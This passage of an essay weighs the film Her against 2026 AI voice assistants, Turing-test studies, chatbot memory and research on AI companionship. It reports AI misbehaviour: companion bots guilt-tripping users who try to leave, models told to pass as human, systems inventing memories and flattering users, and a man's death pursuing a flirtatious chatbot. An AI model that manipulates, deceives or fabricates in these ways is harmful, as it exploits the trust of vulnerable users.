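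Companies also have a reason to stop users from leaving. Quartz cites Harvard Business School research that found companion chatbots using emotional manipulation, such as guilt-tripping, in more than 37% of conversations where users tried to leave. Kurzweil may be right that real AI companions will stay with their users, but if so, subscription fees would be a better explanation than the AIs' spare capacity.

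### Merging with AI

In Kurzweil's alternative ending, Theodore would keep up with Samantha by adding AI to his mind. He has not changed his view. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), a collection of short statements published in November, he described putting language into machines as a way of "expanding who we are" and added, "We expand how we think. That's the definition of humans." Fortune identifies him as an adviser to Subsense, which works on connecting brains to computers, so he has a professional interest in the idea.

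The philosopher Susan Schneider objects in the same collection, in a passage from her Nautilus article. She allows that microchips might replace parts of the brain without ending consciousness. But she warns that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you", so people who enhanced themselves might unknowingly end their own lives.

Kurzweil's usual answer, which he gave in *The Singularity Is Near*, is that a person is a pattern that survives even though the body constantly replaces its material. That addresses the worry about replacing neurons with chips that do the same job. It is a weaker reply to Schneider, because radical enhancement changes the pattern as well as the material. To follow Samantha's conversations with the AI version of Alan Watts, Theodore might have to become someone with different desires.

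The dates are a problem too. Kurzweil expected an AI like Samantha by 2029 and nanobots in the brain in about the 2030s. If the nanobots arrived in 2034, AI would have doubled five times by his rule, a 32-fold gain, before people could merge with it in the way he had in mind. He would reply that people already extend their minds with phones, but Theodore has a phone throughout the film and it doesn't help him understand where Samantha is going.

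Merging would also leave behind anyone who refused, much as the AIs leave humans behind at the end of *Her*. The Nation (2026) quotes Kurzweil as warning that a person who chooses not to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate".

### The missing economy

Hanson thought *Her* was engaging and well made but had a more basic complaint than any of Kurzweil's. Theodore pays a small amount for an AI more powerful than most human minds, then uses it mainly to chat. He doesn't have it do his job, and he and his friends go on earning good money. Hanson compared this to a version of *Titanic* in which the iceberg tears a hole in the ship, but the passengers just walk around the hole and nobody fears that the ship might sink.

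Theodore's job, writing letters for a company's customers, is an example. If a copy of Samantha could write the letters for almost nothing, customers would have little reason to pay the company much more than that, and the company would have little reason to pay Theodore. The same would be true of most desk work.

The best defence of the film is that it covers only about a year, and employers take time to reorganize. METR gives another reason for delay, which is that most jobs involve dealing with other people and have goals that no algorithm can score. But Samantha is good at that kind of work. She picks out Theodore's best letters and gets a publisher interested without his asking. Even if the job losses were still to come, someone in the film should be worried about them.

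Hanson preferred Spielberg's *A.I.*, which Kurzweil ranked below *Her*. In *A.I.*, robots take people's jobs, AI improves gradually, and each robot changes only a little during its life. Hanson and Kurzweil agree on the last point, since Kurzweil also thought Samantha changed too much in a year.

Hanson complained that *Her* leaves the economy unchanged, much as Kurzweil complained that *A.I.* left the rest of its world unchanged. Kurzweil's examples of futuristic details in *Her* were gadgets, such as the game character and the pin-sized cameras, and he never discussed work or wages. He listed Samantha's jobs as assistant and therapist only to argue that she should have stayed, and did not ask what had happened to the people who used to do them.

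## How close are today's chatbots and voice assistants to Samantha?

The voice assistants available when Kurzweil reviewed *Her* were far behind Samantha. Apple's Siri and Google Now could set a timer, place a call or read out the weather, and Microsoft's Cortana and Amazon's Alexa joined them later in 2014. The software tried to match each request to a list of tasks that programmers had prepared. Other requests usually led to a web search or an apology, so the assistants were of little use for talking about something like a divorce.

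ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could discuss a divorce at length, but only in typed text until the company added a voice the following year. In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a model with a warm, playful voice that could laugh, sing or change its tone on request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted just the word "her" on X.

Many listeners thought one of the voices, Sky, sounded like Scarlett Johansson. She said that Altman had asked her in September 2023 to voice the system, that she had declined, and that he had tried again two days before the demonstration. OpenAI replied that it had cast another actress as Sky before contacting Johansson, but it withdrew the voice anyway. Gizmodo still describes Sky as "allegedly based without consent" on Johansson. Either way, OpenAI welcomed the comparison with the film. But a voice like Johansson's is not evidence that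 the system can do what Samantha does.

### Three ways to build a voice

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes three designs for ChatGPT's voice. In the original, one model turned the user's speech into text, a large language model wrote a reply, and a third model read it aloud. The language model received only a transcript, in which "I'm fine" looked the same whether the user was laughing or crying. Replies were also slow, taking 5.4 seconds on average with GPT-4.

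GPT-4o replaced the chain with a single speech-to-speech model, which processed the user's tone directly and replied in about a third of a second on average. But it still took turns. A small separate model, called a turn detector, estimated when the user had finished speaking, so someone who paused to find a word could lose their turn. Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that a detector that triggers too early cuts the user off, while one that triggers too late makes the reply feel sluggish.

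GPT-Live, which OpenAI launched in July 2026, is full-duplex. It takes in sound continuously, even while speaking, and decides many times a second whether to talk, wait, interrupt or murmur "mhmm". When a question needs a web search or careful reasoning, GPT-Live sends it to a stronger model, keeps talking, and works the answer into the conversation when it arrives. OpenAI's server opens a session with that model when the call begins and loads the conversation into it. The stronger model was GPT-5.5 at launch. Since September, developers have been able to use GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

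This arrangement made ChatGPT's voice mode much more capable. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* reports that GPT-Live correctly answered 75.2% of questions on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, compared with 0.7% for the GPT-4o-era voice mode. The gain comes mostly from the model in the background.

GPT-Live's timing seemed better than it was in one test because the internet connection delayed its speech. *InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) played the same recorded speech to seven voice systems. One task inserted 1.5 seconds of silence in the middle of a sentence to see whether the system would wait. GPT-Live appeared to wait in 23 of 30 cases, and it came in on time after 29 of 30 complete questions. But the connection was adding about a second and a half of delay. By the clock on OpenAI's server, GPT-Live had started talking during 28 of the 30 pauses.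 Its overall timing score fell from 86% to 56% when the researchers removed the delay.

People also tend to start replying slightly before the other person finishes, by about 0.15 seconds at the median. But they don't often use a pause to say "You don't need a comma", as GPT-Live did. The researchers' instructions had mentioned correcting grammar on request, which may have encouraged that remark.

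### Passing for a person in text

Chatbots come closest to Samantha in written conversation. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers play 1,023 games, taking turns as judge and as the human to be identified. In each game, the judge exchanged text messages with a person and an AI at the same time for up to five minutes, then picked the one they thought was human. Judges picked GPT-4.5, the best-performing system, over the real person in 73% of its games, compared with the 50% expected if they could not tell the two apart.

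GPT-4.5 managed this only when the researchers gave it the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. It did much worse when they told it only to convince the judge that it was human. The researchers later ran 396 fifteen-minute games with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had retired. They used ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the judges were paying attention.

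| AI system | Picked as the human, 5-minute games | Picked as the human, 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

The judges mostly made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions. Questions about human experience were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because the models' training data includes so much writing about things like being in love. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or tried to override the AI's instructions. So the questions Theodore would naturally ask are a poor way to expose a machine, at least in a short chat.

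In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) repeated the experiment in Finnish. They expected the AI to fail because its training data contained far less Finnish than English. They used ChatGPT 5.2 and let it write its own persona. Over 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were correct 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. Judges often treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, but they were right in only 2 of the 23 cases where they gave that reason.

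Judges who made up their minds were right 52% of the time, but with so few games, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 68%. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions each. The researchers told the AI how long the human's answer was, so that length would not give it away. Neither experiment was nearly as demanding as the two-hour interviews in Kurzweil's wager.

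### Sounding like a person

Samantha has only a voice, and speech is harder to fake than text. For *Human or Machine?* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues recorded 28 people talking in a studio with nine AI systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In an online game, 397 listeners then made 2,968 judgments about whether recorded speakers were human or AI. They mistook the AI systems for humans 7% to 31% of the time, depending on the system. They recognized real people as human in 87% of the English recordings and 70% of the Chinese ones.

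Raters scored the systems close to people for logic and for remembering what had just come up, but much lower on tone and emotion. They also found the systems' personalities mechanical, with too much flattery and formality. For example, one system responded to a plan to spend five days in Korea with "That's absolutely amazing—fantastic choice!"

This test probably understates what AI can do now, because the researchers finished collecting judgments in September 2025, ten months before GPT-Live came out. The recordings lasted only 20 to 60 seconds, and the listeners could not ask anything themselves. The researchers had also evened out the pauses and removed many human conversations with interruptions, which hid some of the systems' worst habits. No published study appears to have repeated the test with GPT-Live. In OpenAI's own comparison, raters who had five-to-ten-minute conversations preferred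 GPT-Live to the older voice mode 75.7% of the time, but this doesn't show whether they would have taken it for a person.

A newer listening test covers the voice alone. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) had six commercial text-to-speech systems read 120 lines that actors had improvised as customer-service staff. Listeners heard the actor and one of the systems over a simulated telephone line. They chose the system in 19% of trials when asked which sounded more like a real person, and in 36% when asked which they would rather talk to. On the second question, the most popular system was about even with the actors, at 49%.

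Theodore only needs to enjoy talking to Samantha, and this evidence suggests that people can enjoy talking to a voice before it sounds fully human. The setting was customer service, though, and a voice that is pleasant for tasks like booking a hotel might become tiresome in more emotional conversations, such as one about a breakup.

Listeners do worse with short clips. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), participants heard 16 excerpts from staged scam calls, some with AI voices and some with human ones, and their average accuracy was below chance. A good synthetic voice can evidently pass as human for a few scripted lines, but keeping that up while responding to someone is harder. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that scripted dialogues read by text-to-speech software fooled their listeners more often than most of the AI systems did.

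Today's systems are also bad at adjusting to a mood. In the film, Samantha and Theodore talk quietly in bed at night. He et al. asked each system ten times to whisper, and GPT-Live did so twice and Google's Gemini Live eight times. When the user whispered first, without asking the system to do the same, the seven systems lowered their voices in only 2 of 35 cases.

### Memory

Samantha goes through Theodore's emails and files within minutes of starting up, and she seems to remember everything he tells her. ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past conversations since April 2025. The app saves notes, finds relevant passages in old chats and adds them to the model's input before it replies. The language model doesn't change during a conversation, whereas Samantha's experiences change her. ChatGPT's character changes mainly when OpenAI replaces the model.

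A long call creates a smaller version of the same problem, because a model can take in only a limited amount at once. According to Uberti and Malkani, GPT-Live condenses the conversation so far while one copy of the model keeps talking. It then loads the condensed version into a second copy and switches over without a gap in the sound. The user shouldn't notice, unless they later bring up a detail that the condensed version left out.

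He and colleagues tested memory over ten spoken conversations of 22 to 24 turns, on everyday tasks such as a grocery list or a road trip. GPT-Live passed 44 of 52 checks and Gemini Live passed 46. In some checks, the user asked about something they had never mentioned, such as which shop to go to, and the right answer was to say so. Across all seven systems, only 40% of these answers were right, and a common mistake was to make something up. A companion that invents shared memories would be worse than one that forgets. The conversations were far too short to show how well any of these systems would remember over the months of Theodore's romance.

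Memory may also matter less to affection than one would expect. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had people talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks. Only some of the AIs could see earlier chats, and participants found these AIs no more engaging, likeable or helpful than the others.

### Acting on the user's behalf

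AI can now do much of Samantha's office work. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. Meta has a rival called Muse.

Voice systems can also carry out tasks. Since August 2026, users of ChatGPT's desktop app have been able to control their computer and direct other AI agents by talking. Yelp uses GPT-Live to answer restaurants' phones and take reservations and food orders. OpenAI says GPT-Live with GPT-6 Astra behind it ranks first on a test of spoken customer-service tasks in areas such as airlines and banking. Users can't tell from that ranking how often the system gets a booking wrong, which they would want to know before giving it access to their email and bank card.

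Samantha's boldest piece of work is sending Theodore's letters to a publisher without asking him. An agent with access to his files and email could do the same today, though it is harder to say whether he would want it to. She also starts conversations, which most voice systems don't do. *EgoVoice* (2026) tested voice systems from before GPT-Live on recordings of people carrying out practical tasks, where a helpful companion might speak up. The systems from OpenAI and Google spoke less than once per session on average, because they were built to wait for the user to speak. Dots can act without a prompt, but ChatGPT's voice still starts when the user taps a button.

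In early 2027, OpenAI may start selling a device closer to Theodore's earpiece. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* cites a Bloomberg report that the company plans a portable speaker with no screen that would run on GPT-Live and learn about its owner over time.

### Being loved

Many people already use AI for company. Before their trial began, Kirk and colleagues surveyed its 2,028 participants, a sample of British adults chosen to match the census. In the previous year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, including 8% who did so weekly and 4% daily. Most had used a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used AI designed for companionship. Heavy users of AI were far more likely than others to have used it for these social and emotional purposes.

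A survey can't show that AI companions make people lonelier, even if it finds that their users are lonelier than others. Lonely people may seek out an AI friend, as Theodore does. Using the AI may also leave people lonelier by reducing their time with others, or something else, such as moving to a new town, may lead to both loneliness and AI use. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to assign people at random to use an AI companion or not.

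In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked 306 ChatGPT users from AI assistants for two weeks and another 319 for a single day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also had more in-person contact. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues things they would normally have asked ChatGPT. The effect is small, and the participants knew which group they were in. They used ChatGPT mostly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of their conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary use of AI can displace some human contact, but it doesn't show how an AI companion affects someone who wants one.

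Kirk and colleagues tested that more directly. They randomly assigned the adults in their survey to versions of Llama 3.1, an AI model from Meta, that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship. The researchers made these versions by finding a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with warmth, humour and personal disclosure, then adding or subtracting it in measured amounts. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

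At first, people found the warmer versions more engaging by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap was 4 points. Attachment to the warmer versions grew, however. People who had one felt sadder when their conversations ended, and this sadness increased over the month, while their sense that the AI understood them declined. After four weeks, the researchers found no benefit to participants' mental or social health. The participants had not sought a companion, so they may have cared less for theirs than Theodore would.

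Other experiments have found short-term benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes one in which an AI companion relieved loneliness better than watching YouTube and about as well as talking to a human stranger. In another, daily texting with a randomly chosen person helped more than daily texting with an AI, though the human partners had a slight advantage because the pairs had met briefly in person beforehand.

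### Is the likeness only on the surface?

Jonze finds it awkward when people compliment him on the "incredible user interface" he gave Samantha. In June 2026 he called the likeness superficial and said that "the AIs that pretend to be human" are "manipulative". He wants children to grow up knowing that chatbots will be convincing, seductive and useful, but are still "an incredible system of pattern recognition". Kurzweil, by contrast, had admired the idea of lovable software.

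Kurzweil and Jonze could both be right, because Kurzweil was describing how people would respond to such an AI, and Jonze is worried about the AI itself. The evidence favours Kurzweil on how people respond. They grow attached to chatbots much less capable than Samantha, as the grief over GPT-4o showed.

Jonze's charge of pretending fits the Turing tests well, because the winning systems were told to pass as human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models". Pretending has also had serious consequences outside the laboratory. Gizmodo recalls a man with cognitive impairments who died in 2025 while trying to reach New York to meet a flirtatious Meta chatbot. But Samantha never hides what she is, and a companion app that is open about being software isn't pretending either. It could still manipulate people, such as by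 making them feel guilty about logging off.

Jonze's deeper point is that Samantha has a will of her own. Conversation alone can't settle whether a chatbot does, since one instructed to sound independent would say much the same things. Kirk and colleagues could make an AI more or less eager for a relationship by changing a single number. This seems to support Jonze but isn't decisive, because drugs and hormones can also change how affectionate people are. The more troubling difference is that a company chooses the AI's setting, and a company that sells companionship has a reason to choose whichever setting makes users most attached. In the trial, attachment peaked at a moderately warm setting. The researchers also scored 100 AI models and found that models became more relationship-seeking each year from 2023 to 2025. The typical 2025 model was already warmer than the unaltered Llama.
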